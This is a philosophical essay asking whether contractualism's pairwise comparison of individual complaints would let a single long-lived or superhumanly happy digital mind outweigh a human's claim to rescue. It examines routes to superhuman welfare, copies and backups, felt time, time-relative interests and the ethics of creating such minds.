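# Super-beneficiaries and pairwise comparison: does contractualism still protect a human when a digital mind could lose more?

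## Pairwise comparison, and beings that could lose more than any human

Contractualism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon gave the theory its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). When people's interests conflict, contractualists of this kind use pairwise comparison. They compare each individual's complaint with every other individual's and side with whoever has the strongest. They do not add complaints together. A person facing death has a stronger complaint than a person facing a headache, so they would prevent the death even if that left a billion people with headaches.

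Pairwise comparison protects whoever has the most to lose. Among humans, the differences are fairly modest. One patient may stand to lose sixty years of life and another ten, but nobody stands to lose a million years. A digital mind, meaning one that runs on a computer instead of a brain and might one day be conscious, would have vastly more to lose by dying if it could live vastly longer or better than a human. Pairwise comparison would then seem to favour it over any human who needed the same rescuer.

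### Reasonable rejection and the individualist restriction

Scanlon judges principles first, then uses them to judge acts. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) describes a principle as a claim that certain considerations give anyone sufficient reason to act in a certain way under certain conditions. An example of a bad principle is that a passer-by may leave a stranger to drown in order to keep his shoes dry. Under the formula in Scanlon's 1998 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces, an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles for everyone's conduct that "no one could reasonably reject". The people judging these principles are looking for a basis for informed and unforced agreement, so the agreement can't rest on ignorance or threats.

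Almost any principle burdens someone, so a person can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens her. She also has to consider what the alternatives would do to other people. Suppose a principle would leave her with a broken finger, and every alternative would cause someone else to lose a leg. If she is reasonable, she withdraws her objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts complaints with pains, since a person can withdraw a complaint on learning that someone else has a weightier one but can't withdraw a headache on learning that someone else has a migraine. This is how contractualists hope to balance one person's interests against another's without adding anything up.

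Scanlon also limits the reasons people may give for rejecting a principle. Derek Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, calls this limit the individualist restriction. Anyone who rejects a principle must appeal to what it would mean for herself or for some other single person. She may not object on behalf of a group or add up benefits or burdens across people.

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Let c(i, a) be the strength of individual i's complaint against option a. A utilitarian who thought in terms of complaints would add up c(i, a) across all individuals and choose the option with the smallest sum. Someone who compares pairwise would instead find the largest single c(i, a) under each option and choose the option where it is smallest. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, states the contractualist requirement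 in much this way. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on charitable giving, it becomes advice that a donor should compare one individual's claim to aid with that of every other relevant individual and, if one claim is much stronger than the rest, help that person.

(A "claim" here is an individual's call for someone to spare her a loss. A "complaint" is the same call, seen as her objection if nobody does.)

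Parfit reports that Scanlon relaxed the rule in two cases. The number of people on each side may break a tie between equal burdens, and it may also count when one burden is not much smaller than the other. The rule still applies in full when one burden is great and the other is tiny.

Contractualism forbids adding different people's reasons together, partly because an act must be justifiable to each person, which seems to require considering each person's own reasons. The political philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore "the separateness of persons", the fact that each person has one life and gains nothing when a stranger's life goes better. *One by one*, Steuwer's doctoral thesis on that idea, argues that respecting it requires considering each person's point of view separately.

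Scanlon's other reason, in a passage that Parfit quotes, is that the sum of many small benefits has no weight as a justification because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". If a billion people each have a small pleasure, no single person enjoys all billion pleasures.

### The transmitter room

Scanlon's own example is an accident at a television station, which Suikkanen describes most fully. Jones, an engineer, is inspecting the main transmitter during the World Cup final when it falls on him, trapping him and giving him constant, painful electric shocks. The broadcast continues. The only way to stop the shocks is to cut the wires, which would black out the match for half an hour for billions of viewers.

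With enough viewers, their total disappointment outweighs Jones's pain, so a utilitarian has to leave him where he is. Many people find this unacceptable. Pairwise comparison instead weighs Jones's loss against each viewer's loss separately. Each viewer would miss half an hour of football, which is almost nothing compared with half an hour of shocks. Adding more viewers doesn't strengthen any one viewer's case, so the rescuer should cut the wires.

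Suikkanen explains why the total cannot be brought in some other way. To accept his fate as reasonable, Jones would need someone to tell him how disappointing it would be to forgo the combined joy of billions of viewers. Nobody has that joy, so nobody can tell him this. A utilitarian who cites the total is speaking from a general point of view that no individual holds.

Parfit thought the restriction was the wrong explanation of such verdicts. He had already attacked it in *Justifiability to each person* (2003), and his later paper tests it with two cases about a patient called Jack. In the first, Jack and several others are 25. Without treatment, Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70, and the doctors can give either Jack 40 more years or each of the others five. Treating Jack seems right, perhaps even if the doctors could instead help twenty or more others. In the second case, everyone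 will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can give Jack 40 more years, or they can give five more years to Jack and to each of a million others. The restriction implies that they should again give Jack the 40 years, which Parfit calls "clearly false". He concludes that Jack's claim in the first case depended on how badly off he would otherwise have been, not on the size of his loss. Whether he is right matters a good deal when the individual with the most to lose is not the worst off.

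Scanlon has also come to doubt his treatment of the transmitter room, for his own reasons. He now calls it a mistake to have barred all addition across persons. He thinks someone who considers rejecting a principle has to take into account the reasons of everybody on the other side. It was arbitrary to let her look only at the strongest of them, so numbers can matter. The viewers still lose, because reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and he does not think a stranger's momentary enjoyment is relevant when someone else is in great pain. Even if the station had promised its viewers an uninterrupted match, he argues, Jones's need would undermine its obligation to them, leaving nothing on their side to add up. But when the station only has to schedule maintenance, the viewers' enjoyment is relevant and their number matters.

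This is a large concession. Scanlon admits that which reasons are relevant is broadly a moral question, so the theory explains less than he once hoped. But one part of the restriction remains, which is that a ground for rejecting a principle must be a single individual's personal reason.

The protection still holds if digital minds replace the viewers. Suppose a power station has a little electricity left. Its operator can keep a woman's life support running, which would give her 40 more good years, or send the electricity to a trillion digital minds. If one unit of wellbeing is the amount in one good human year, each digital mind would gain a thousandth of a unit, or about nine good hours.

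The digital minds would gain a billion units between them, 25 million times what the woman would lose, so a utilitarian would have to let her die. Pairwise comparison instead weighs her loss of 40 units against each digital mind's gain of 0.001. Her loss is 40,000 times larger, so her claim prevails, and it would still prevail if there were a trillion trillion digital minds.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

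The transmitter room example is about many small gains outweighing one great loss. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, instead attacked utilitarianism with an example of a single enormous gainer. He imagined "utility monsters", who get "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. Each sacrifice raises total utility, so utilitarians seem bound to approve of sacrificing everyone to such a monster. Essential Scholars (2022), in a chapter on Nozick, present the monster as part of his case for rights, which utilitarians would override whenever total utility would be higher as a result.

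For a long time this looked like a purely theoretical problem. Parfit remarked in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, and that a very large population gives similar results and is easier to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite the remark and argue that population size is only one of several ways in which digital minds could outdo humans. They also replace the word "monster", which they consider pejorative and ambiguous, with two terms.

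A *super-beneficiary* is a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources. A *super-patient* is a being with superhuman moral status, which means its interests count for more in their own right than a human's do. If a human and a super-patient have equally painful toothaches, the super-patient's counts for more. Shulman and Bostrom treat super-patients as the more controversial possibility, because some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing could exceed it. Even if those philosophers are right, a super-beneficiary's interests could outweigh a human's, as long as the digital mind has at least equal moral status and more wellbeing at stake.

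A contractualist, however, has to distinguish how efficiently a mind turns resources into wellbeing from how much it has to lose. A digital mind that gets a good year from a hundredth of the resources a human needs for one is by definition a super-beneficiary. But if it will run for only one year regardless, it has far less to lose than most humans have. Some of the nine routes to superhuman welfare that Shulman and Bostrom list, such as cheap living and rapid copying, mainly lower the cost of wellbeing or increase the number of minds, while others, such as faster thinking, could increase what a single mind has at stake. *Questions about and Objections to* *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a reply to their paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly cautions that digital minds may come to outnumber humans without any one of them being better at producing wellbeing. The distinction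 matters even more under pairwise comparison, which gives no weight to collective claims, so the super-beneficiaries that threaten a human are those that could each lose far more than she could.

Shulman and Bostrom warn non-utilitarians not to "fancy themselves immune" to the utility monster. They argue that even if nobody violates anyone's rights, utility monsters could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and scarce resources, which would reduce what humans could justifiably claim. A contractualist might reply that she never cared about total welfare. That reply works against a trillion minds with nine hours each at stake, but it fails against a single mind with a million good years ahead of it because of the rationale for the individualist restriction.

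Scanlon dismissed the viewers' total enjoyment because no individual experienced it, but the digital mind would itself enjoy all of its million years. When it objects to dying, it speaks only for itself and cites only what would happen to it, as the restriction requires. A human competing with it therefore can't dismiss its claim for the reason Jones could dismiss the viewers'.

A contractualist also cannot easily object to the mind adding up its years, because she does the same for humans whenever she says that losing 40 years is worse than losing five. Scanlon relies on this kind of addition too, under the name "intrapersonal aggregation". The trivial effects of many people's acts can add up to a serious burden on one person, and she may object to the whole burden.

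If a billion of the trillion minds each stood to gain a thousandth of a unit, they would together gain a million units, but none of them would have a claim anywhere near as large as the woman's. If one mind stood to gain the same million units, its claim would be 25,000 times the size of hers. A utilitarian would let her die in both cases because the total is the same. A contractualist would save her in the first case but not in the second.

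The idea behind pairwise comparison seems like common sense when applied to humans. Parfit's Greater Burden Principle, which Suikkanen quotes, permits people to impose a burden on someone if that is their only way of saving someone else from a much greater one. But if some beings can bear burdens thousands of times greater than any human's, the principle appears to favor them in every conflict where their lives are at stake. Nozick objected that utilitarianism would always favor a "utility monster", and contractualists must answer the same objection here.

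### One human and one digital mind

In one example, a rescuer can save only one of two individuals from death. H is a human who has had 40 units of wellbeing and would have 40 more if saved. D is a digital mind that would have 1,000,000 more if saved. There are two versions of D, which differ only in their past. Young D has had 40 units so far, the same as H, and old D has had 1,000.

| | Units so far | Further units if rescued | Lifetime total in case of death | Lifetime total in case of rescue |
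|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Young D | 40 | 1,000,000 | 40 | 1,000,040 |
| Old D | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Suppose first that D is conscious, has the same moral status as H, and can understand and weigh reasons. The last condition is needed because Scanlon takes the part of morality he describes to cover only rational beings. Suppose also that neither H nor D caused the danger, the rescuer owes nothing special to either, the forecasts are certain, and death would be painless for both. We consider two versions of D because of Jack. If Parfit is right that a claim depends heavily on how badly off someone would otherwise be, then it should matter that old D has already had twenty-five times as much as H, and young D no more than H.

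On the simplest reading, the strength of a complaint is the size of the loss in units. If the rescuer saves H, the strongest complaint is D's, at 1,000,000, and if the rescuer saves D, it is H's, at 40. H's complaint is weaker, so the rescuer should save D and let H die.

The naive verdict favors D by a wide margin. Even if H were a newborn with 80 good years ahead, D's loss would still be 12,500 times greater. It also makes no difference which D is in danger, because past wellbeing is not part of the calculation. Scanlon's revised account doesn't help H either. It lets the reasons of several people add up against a rejection, but H faces only one opponent, whose reason is already larger than hers. A utilitarian would reach the same verdict from the same two numbers.

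A contractualist can resist this conclusion in several ways. She can question whether D is one individual with a million units at stake, and whether D has any standing to complain. If she accepts both, she can still question the size of D's loss. D would go on to have a million units if it survived, but the loss that death inflicts on D now may be a different amount, particularly if the mind that would enjoy the last of those years has little in common with the mind in danger today.

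Even if D's loss would be as large as the figure implies, it doesn't follow that D has the stronger claim to rescue, because a greater capacity for wellbeing may not strengthen a being's claim. A contractualist could also give claims more weight the worse off the claimant is, as Parfit urged. That would favour H over old D. It is much less clear how it would help H against young D, who would die having had exactly as much as H.

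She could also change the number of humans. If a thousand people were in H's position, strict pairwise comparison would give them no stronger a case against D than H has alone. Someone who lets claims add up when each is strong enough relative to the opposing claim might reach a different answer.

H may also have grounds for refusing that do not depend on the size of her loss. Parfit read Scanlon as always siding with the greater burden. Scanlon complains that Parfit considered only what was at stake in the particular case and left out what it would be like to live under the principle. H could make the same objection. A principle that let rescuers abandon her for D would also apply to every other human whenever a being like D needed the same rescuer, and all of them would have to live knowing this.

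## Whether one digital mind would have more at stake, and whether its complaint counts

In the example of H and D, D has a million units to lose, but that total could be made up in different ways. D might live a million years about as well as a human does, or a thousand years a thousand times as well. Or "D" might be a name for a million short-lived copies with one unit each, in which case no single individual would have a large complaint.

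### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

A contractualist has to identify which of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes would give a single mind more to lose. She also has to ask what wellbeing is, since some routes work only on some theories of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that things like knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for someone whether or not she enjoys them.

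| Route | What would change | Theory of wellbeing it needs | Would one mind lose more by dying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | More minds, very quickly | Any | No |
| Cost of living | Cheaper upkeep | Any | No |
| Subjective speed | More experience per calendar year | Any on which felt time counts | Yes, if felt time counts |
| Hedonic skew | More of life spent in pleasure | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure | Yes, up to a limit |
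| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than any human's | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure | Yes |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants that are easy to satisfy | Preference theories | Hardly |
| Preference strength | Wants of superhuman strength | Preference theories | Yes, if strengths share a scale |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Deeper knowledge, friendship and achievement | Objective list or flourishing theories | Yes |
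| Mind scale | Much larger minds | Any on which welfare grows with size | Yes |

Reproductive capacity matters a great deal to a utilitarian. Copying software is quick, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime if there were enough hardware to run them. But a pairwise comparison would consider each copy's loss separately, however many copies there were.

Shulman and Bostrom's first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers objects that large numbers show only that the group's total will be large, not that digital minds are efficient as a group, let alone individually. He thinks Shulman and Bostrom conflate these claims, though he allows that they may just have put the subsection in the wrong place.

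Mathers is right that numbers alone don't make any mind a super-beneficiary. But Shulman and Bostrom don't miss the distinction altogether. Their abstract separates the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the claims of exceptional individuals, and the passage Mathers quotes is about the "collective strength" of the copies' claims. For a contractualist, his objection removes reproduction from the list of ways to be a super-beneficiary but leaves faster, happier and larger minds on it, and one such mind is enough to threaten H.

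Rapid copying has one side effect that should worry a contractualist. Shulman and Bostrom expect firms might often erase "obsolete" minds to run newer ones on the same hardware. An erased mind could be mature, recently started and capable of living for a very long time. It would lose that whole future and could object on its own behalf. But its complaint would come from its potential lifespan, and would be just as strong if nobody had copied it.

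Needing less energy to live is similar. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The ten can't pool their claims, but even one of them would gain twelve times as much from the energy as the human would. Low energy needs can therefore strengthen a single mind's claim to a share of resources. They don't strengthen D's claim to be rescued, because D would lose the same future however much energy it required.

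Digital minds whose preferences are easy to satisfy might have almost nothing to lose. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants somebody to press a certain red button at least once. The stars will still be there after the first mind dies, and once somebody has pressed the button, the second mind's death can't undo that. If satisfying these preferences is all that makes their lives go well, they lose nothing by being switched off. A mind with strong preferences about its own future might have more to lose than a human, if there were a common scale for comparing the strength of their preferences.

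On a hedonistic theory, D could have more to lose because it would feel good more of the time. Human brains cut pleasures short through boredom and tolerance, and engineers could leave these out. But D's advantage per year could not exceed the gap between an ordinary human hour and the best one unless D had pleasures that no human can have. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such pleasures may be possible, because natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much.

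Mathers doubts that a mind that never tired of a pleasure could function, since it might repeat the same one forever. A hedonist could still call this an excellent life, but an objective list theorist who thinks the best lives balance several goods might judge it worse than an ordinary human's. Mathers raises the same worry about minds designed to excel at one good, such as friendship or intellectual achievement, perhaps at the expense of all the others.

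Shulman and Bostrom ask whether welfare grows faster or slower than the cost of building a larger mind. If it grows more slowly, building vast numbers of tiny minds maximises total welfare, and if it grows faster, building a few giant ones does. A contractualist can ignore the cost, because as long as larger minds have more welfare at all, a big enough one will have more to lose than H.

None of the nine routes is simply a longer life, although Shulman and Bostrom mention that digital minds need not age. A longer life is the least speculative way for D to have a million units, because it requires no pleasures or achievements outside the human range. D only has to keep existing and remain the same individual throughout.

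### Backups and copies

Suppose D's hardware is about to be destroyed. If another server holds a complete copy of D's current state, and somebody will start it next week, D's loss looks more like a week under anaesthetic than the loss of a million good years. H's loss of 40 would then be far larger. So the naive verdict assumes that D has no usable backup.

An unreliable backup helps H much less. Some contractualists discount a possible loss by its probability. On that approach, even a 99 per cent chance of recovery would leave D with an expected loss of 10,000 units. H would have the stronger complaint only if the chance of losing D for good were below 1 in 25,000.

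An old backup is a harder case. If it dates from last year, the restarted mind will remember nothing since. Perhaps D will have survived with a year's amnesia and lost fairly little. Or perhaps D will have died and been replaced by a very similar mind. In that case the new mind's million years do nothing for D, just as an identical twin's survival would do nothing for H if she died. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact or almost exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one.

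Copies that run at the same time raise this problem too. Imagine a thousand copies of one mind, each with one good year left, in a burning building where H is also trapped. If they are a thousand individuals, the strongest digital complaint is worth one unit, and H's complaint, worth 40, is stronger. If they are one individual in a thousand places, that individual's complaint is worth a thousand units, because contractualists let a person add up her own losses. The rescuer would then have to abandon H, even though only her way of counting the copies has changed.

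Scanlon's reason for refusing to add up the football viewers' pleasures suggests counting the copies separately. No copy experiences what the others experience, so nobody would enjoy all thousand years. Counting them separately also prevents a mind from strengthening its claim by copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a comparable safeguard for elections, in which anyone who duplicated herself might have to share her voting power with her duplicates. If all thousand copies had the same thoughts at the same moments, it might be less clear that there were a thousand experiences, but if there were only one, only one good year would be at stake.

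Treating the copies as one person sometimes weakens their complaint. If the fire threatens a single copy while the other 999 are safe elsewhere, that person loses one of her thousand instances and carries on living. If each copy is instead a separate person, the one in the fire dies and loses everything it had.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, faced the same difficulty in forecasting how many digital minds there will be. Operators can move, clone or fork a system, so counting machines isn't enough. One model on one cluster of chips might also serve as a hundred virtual friends. Shiller would count these as a hundred minds, because he counts minds by their relationships with users. That seems sensible for a forecast, but a rescuer can't use the number of relationships to decide how much one mind has to lose.

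### Whether a faster mind has more to lose

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than humans, because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. They think that what such a mind gains from a longer life should be measured in felt time rather than clock time. A version of D that will run for 40 more calendar years at 25,000 times human speed has a million good years of felt time ahead, even though it has the same 40 calendar years left as H.

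In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) argues that felt duration has no importance in itself. He first distinguishes it from beliefs about how long an experience lasted. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, it must be because the experience itself differs, and Mogensen considers how it might.

According to one theory, how long an event feels depends on how fast a person's thoughts move relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took about five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. On this theory, everything else seemed slow because the student's thoughts were racing. Mogensen finds this plausible as psychology, but he can't see why a pain would be worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts were moving faster.

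On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen argues against inferring that more frames of pain must mean more pain, because a mind could be conscious continuously, with no frames to count, and a long pain would still be worse for it than a short one.

The best reason he can find for caring about frames is that consciousness might flicker on and off, and a faster frame rate would leave less empty time between flashes. If each flash of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing the gaps makes the pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x, which is two if flashes and gaps are equally long. For the factor to reach 25,000, humans would have to be conscious for only one 25,000th of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

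Many people resist this conclusion because of a thought experiment about simulation. In it, tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recording to simulate her life, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems they must all contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

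Mogensen argues that one experience can be better or worse than another even if their subjects can't tell them apart. He imagines a mind with almost no memory feeling a constant pain for one second, and the same mind feeling it for two. Each moment of the shorter pain feels identical to the moment twice as far into the longer one, but the longer pain still seems worse. He also rejects the argument that two runs of the same computation must be equally good or bad even if one is slower. Abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes, and he thinks this makes them incomplete as models of a conscious mind.

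These replies weaken the argument from simulation, but they don't make clock time look much better. A reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, objected that slowing a processor only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and that these pauses seem to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If clock time were the measure, an operator could also create a super-beneficiary by running a mind very slowly. A simulation that took a million calendar years to run one ordinary human life would have about as much to lose at its start as D does.

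Mogensen is tentative, and in the summary he gives a 10 to 30 per cent probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Jason Schukraft, whose work inspired the paper, had put it at 70 per cent. Mogensen also recommends giving significantly less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds.

His argument would help H most against a hedonist. A mind that thinks 25,000 times faster than H could finish far more projects in 40 years, and an objective list theorist could count those achievements without deciding how long anything felt. If D's million years are calendar years at ordinary human speed, both measures give the same answer and his argument doesn't help H.

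### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), asking about computer systems capable of subjective experience. They recruited 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

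Participants in one survey were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after its creation, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0 per cent and the median was 7.5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 23.1 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

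Many doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, or would have a commercial reason to, since smaller systems are cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought that welfare might not increase in proportion to computing power, because a more powerful mind might make finer distinctions between its experiences without feeling any of them more strongly. Others questioned whether "1,000 times human welfare" means anything. If it doesn't, comparing D's million units with H's 40 is meaningless too, unless the million just counts years that are each about as good as a human's.

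Some participants, however, saw no reason for welfare to stop near the human level once biology no longer limits it. Some suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. If digital super-beneficiaries existed, a few of them could account for nearly all digital welfare, so their share might be close to either zero or 100%.

The low median is only mildly reassuring for H, because the question was about shares of a total within a ten-year window, and pairwise comparison doesn't depend on totals. Even if super-beneficiaries contributed a tiny fraction of all digital welfare, H's rescuer could still save one of them instead of her.

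### Who can complain

Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on many views that value the creation of good lives, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries would be a catastrophe. On a contractualist view, it is hard to say whom this failure would wrong. If nobody builds a mind that would have had a million good years, nobody has lost those years. A mind can complain about missing out on wellbeing only if it exists, or will exist whatever the agent chooses.

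(A mind that somebody creates for a life of misery is different, since it would exist and could object to its creation.)

This matters when a firm plans to erase an old mind and run a newer one in its place. The old mind can object to being erased. If the firm spares it and never starts the newer mind, the newer mind has no complaint, even though it might have had a far longer and happier life.

Shulman and Bostrom worry that if only existing people count, nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Mathers replies that someone can deny that there is any reason to create happy people and still think it better to protect whoever will be born, even if doing so changes which people are born.

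D must also be someone to whom others owe a justification. In the example, D can weigh reasons, so it can object for itself. An endlessly blissful mind that couldn't understand a principle would be a harder case. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon considered whether a trustee might object on behalf of a creature that can feel pain but can't assess reasons. If contractualists allow trustees, the blissful mind's trustee could object that it would lose a million units. Otherwise, the mind has no complaint to weigh against H's, though there may be other moral reasons not to destroy it.

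It may be impossible to tell whether D is conscious. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* compares such cases to that of a coma patient who may still be able to suffer. It would be wrong to inject her with something that would be agonising if she could. The essay puts the chance that AI systems could matter morally for their own sake at about 70 per cent. That is a good reason for caution, but it is less clear how to weigh D's complaint against a human's when D may not be conscious. If the rescuer multiplied D's million units by the probability that D is conscious, a 1 per cent chance would leave 10,000 units, and D's complaint would still outweigh H's.

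### Agar's argument against creating such minds

H might do better to object to the decision to create D. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong*, objects in this way to creating "post-persons", beings that biotechnology or cybernetics has raised above the moral status of ordinary persons. In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, they are super-patients. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as humans deserve, but he thinks this could still be terrible for humans. People accept painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to help treat human diseases, and by analogy post-persons might be entitled to experiment on people.

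Agar argues that humans couldn't complain about sacrifices that their lower status justified, but they could complain about the earlier choice to create post-persons, beings whose needs would come before theirs. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, and if they never exist, they have no needs to meet. He compares this to a future in which climate change has made food scarce and officials ration it by impeccable rules. People who starve should direct their complaints at those who let the scarcity arise.

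The same reasoning applies to super-beneficiaries, whose claims could defeat human claims even if both have the same status. Pairwise comparison seems to strengthen this reasoning, because D has no complaint if nobody creates it, but if somebody does, H's rescuer may later save D instead of her.

But other humans may have complaints against leaving D uncreated. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Agar doubts that humans would be compensated. He expects post-persons to share benefits with humans only after meeting all their own needs, just as doctors don't put monkeys on the waiting list for Parkinson's treatments that monkeys helped to develop.

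For a contractualist, it matters who benefits from D's creation. If D's research would cure H of a fatal disease, H's complaint about D's creation is weaker. If it would cure a stranger instead, H's complaint is no weaker, but the stranger can object to a ban on creating D, and she may have as much to lose as H.

H would also have to be already alive, or at least someone who would exist whether or not anyone created D. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a choice would affect which humans come into existence later. A woman born a century after D would probably never have existed without it, so she couldn't say that its creation had made her worse off. Humans who were alive at the time could blame D's makers, but not D, which had no more say in its creation than they had in theirs.

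## How to measure what each stands to lose

Once D exists and can complain, the rescuer has to compare its loss with H's. The naive verdict rests on comparing them in units of wellbeing, but a contractualist doesn't have to compare them that way. Scanlon accepts that a reason's strength often increases with the quantity at stake, since anyone has more reason to avoid five hours of pain than five minutes. He adds that inferring the reason's strength from the quantity requires a normative judgement, and that the quantity alone doesn't always determine the strength.

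Scanlon (1996) argued in *The Status of Well-Being* that the measures of wellbeing people use in moral arguments are already moral conceptions, shaped partly by what people think they owe one another. This gives a contractualist some freedom in choosing a measure, and a temptation to pick whichever one saves H. She needs a reason for her choice that would still hold if no human were in danger.

### Total wellbeing

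The simplest measure is the number of units lost. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, calls this way of measuring the badness of death the Life Comparative Account. It subtracts the life that death cuts short from the life someone would have had without dying, which gives the 40 units and the million units of the naive verdict.

The comparison is hardest to defend if each of D's years would be far better than a human's. Scanlon doubts that any general theory can determine how to weigh enjoyment against success in one's aims, even within a human life.

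He also denies that wellbeing is a sum of small successes. Someone on holiday may aim to swim every day and to show her child an unusual bird, but achieving these aims hardly makes her life better. Her career, friendships and family matter much more. So even if D lived a million pleasant years, its life might not be 12,500 times as good as an 80-year human life.

Doubts of this kind make the figure of one million less certain, but they do little to help H. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, D would still lose 1,000 units, 25 times H's loss.

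McMahan's objection is about human deaths. If the badness of death depends only on how much good life it takes away, the worst time to die is right after beginning to exist. Nearly everyone thinks people begin to exist before birth, so a fetus would lose more by dying than a child or young adult would. McMahan finds this deeply implausible. By the same reasoning, a copy of D that an engineer started one second ago would have a slightly stronger claim to rescue than a D with forty years of memories and plans.

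### Time-relative interests

McMahan's alternative begins with a thought experiment of Parfit's. A surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his two brothers. Two people wake up, and the dying man can't be both. But Parfit thought the man would keep most of what matters in survival, because each of the two would have his memories, desires and character. If so, psychological relations like these give people reason to care about their own futures, and the relations can be strong or weak.

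On McMahan's account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly she is now related to her future self who would receive it. A fetus would gain a great deal from the life ahead of it, but it has almost no psychological connection to the adult who would live that life, so its interest in surviving is weak.

McMahan gives no formula. The simplest would multiply the benefit in each future year by a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the relation, and add up the results. Suppose that the relation weakens by 1 per cent a year for both H and D, and that each of D's years is as good as a good human year. H's interest in surviving is then worth about 33 units and D's about 100. If the relation weakens by 5 per cent a year, the figures are about 17 and 20. D stands to lose more in both cases, but the ratio is far below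 the naive 25,000 to 1.

That result depends on how D's million units are spread over time. If D would live for a thousand years, each a thousand times as good as a human year, its interest would be worth about 100,000 units at the 1 per cent rate, because so much of the benefit would arrive while the relation was still strong. Discounting the distant future therefore weakens a claim based on a very long life much more than one based on a very good life.

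Even with a very long life, the relation has to fade almost to nothing. If a thousandth of it lasted forever, D's million ordinary years would be worth at least 1,000 units. McMahan thinks a bare continuing capacity for consciousness gives someone a reason to care about her future. If she were about to be tortured after a process erased everything in her mind, it would be rational for her to fear the torture. But he thinks this relation gives her much weaker reason, if any, to care about future benefits, especially distant ones.

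McMahan's view of what counts as a connection could help H more directly. Parfit thought that a later mental state could be connected to an earlier one whatever caused the resemblance, so waking up as a perfect replica would be as good as surviving. McMahan requires both states to belong to the same functional brain matter, and he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to his replica. In a million years D would need new hardware many times. If the requirement applies to computer chips, and engineers will move D to a new machine in ten years, D's present interest covers at most ten ordinary years, which is less than H's 33 units. But D might keep its connections if engineers replaced its parts gradually. And if D's years were a thousand times as good as H's, D would have more at stake even with only ten of them.

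Discounting has the problem of favoring minds that never change. An engineer could give D a perfect memory and a fixed character, so that the mind at the end of the million years closely resembled the mind in danger today. Its interest would then be worth nearly the full million years. A human who would learn a great deal and outgrow most of her opinions would have a weaker claim than one who wouldn't, and it seems odd to penalize her for maturing.

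### The share of a possible life

A contractualist could instead measure each loss as a share of the whole life. H loses 40 of a possible 80 units, or 50 per cent. Young D loses 1,000,000 of 1,000,040, or 99.996 per cent, and old D loses 99.9 per cent. This reduces D's advantage to about 2 to 1, and nobody has to decide whether a unit means the same for H and D, because each percentage is calculated within a single life.

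D still wins, but only because H has already lived half her life and D has lived almost none of its own. A newborn human with 80 good years ahead would lose 100 per cent of its life, and would narrowly beat young D. H herself would beat a D that had already lived 600,000 of its million years, even though D would lose 10,000 times as many years as she would.

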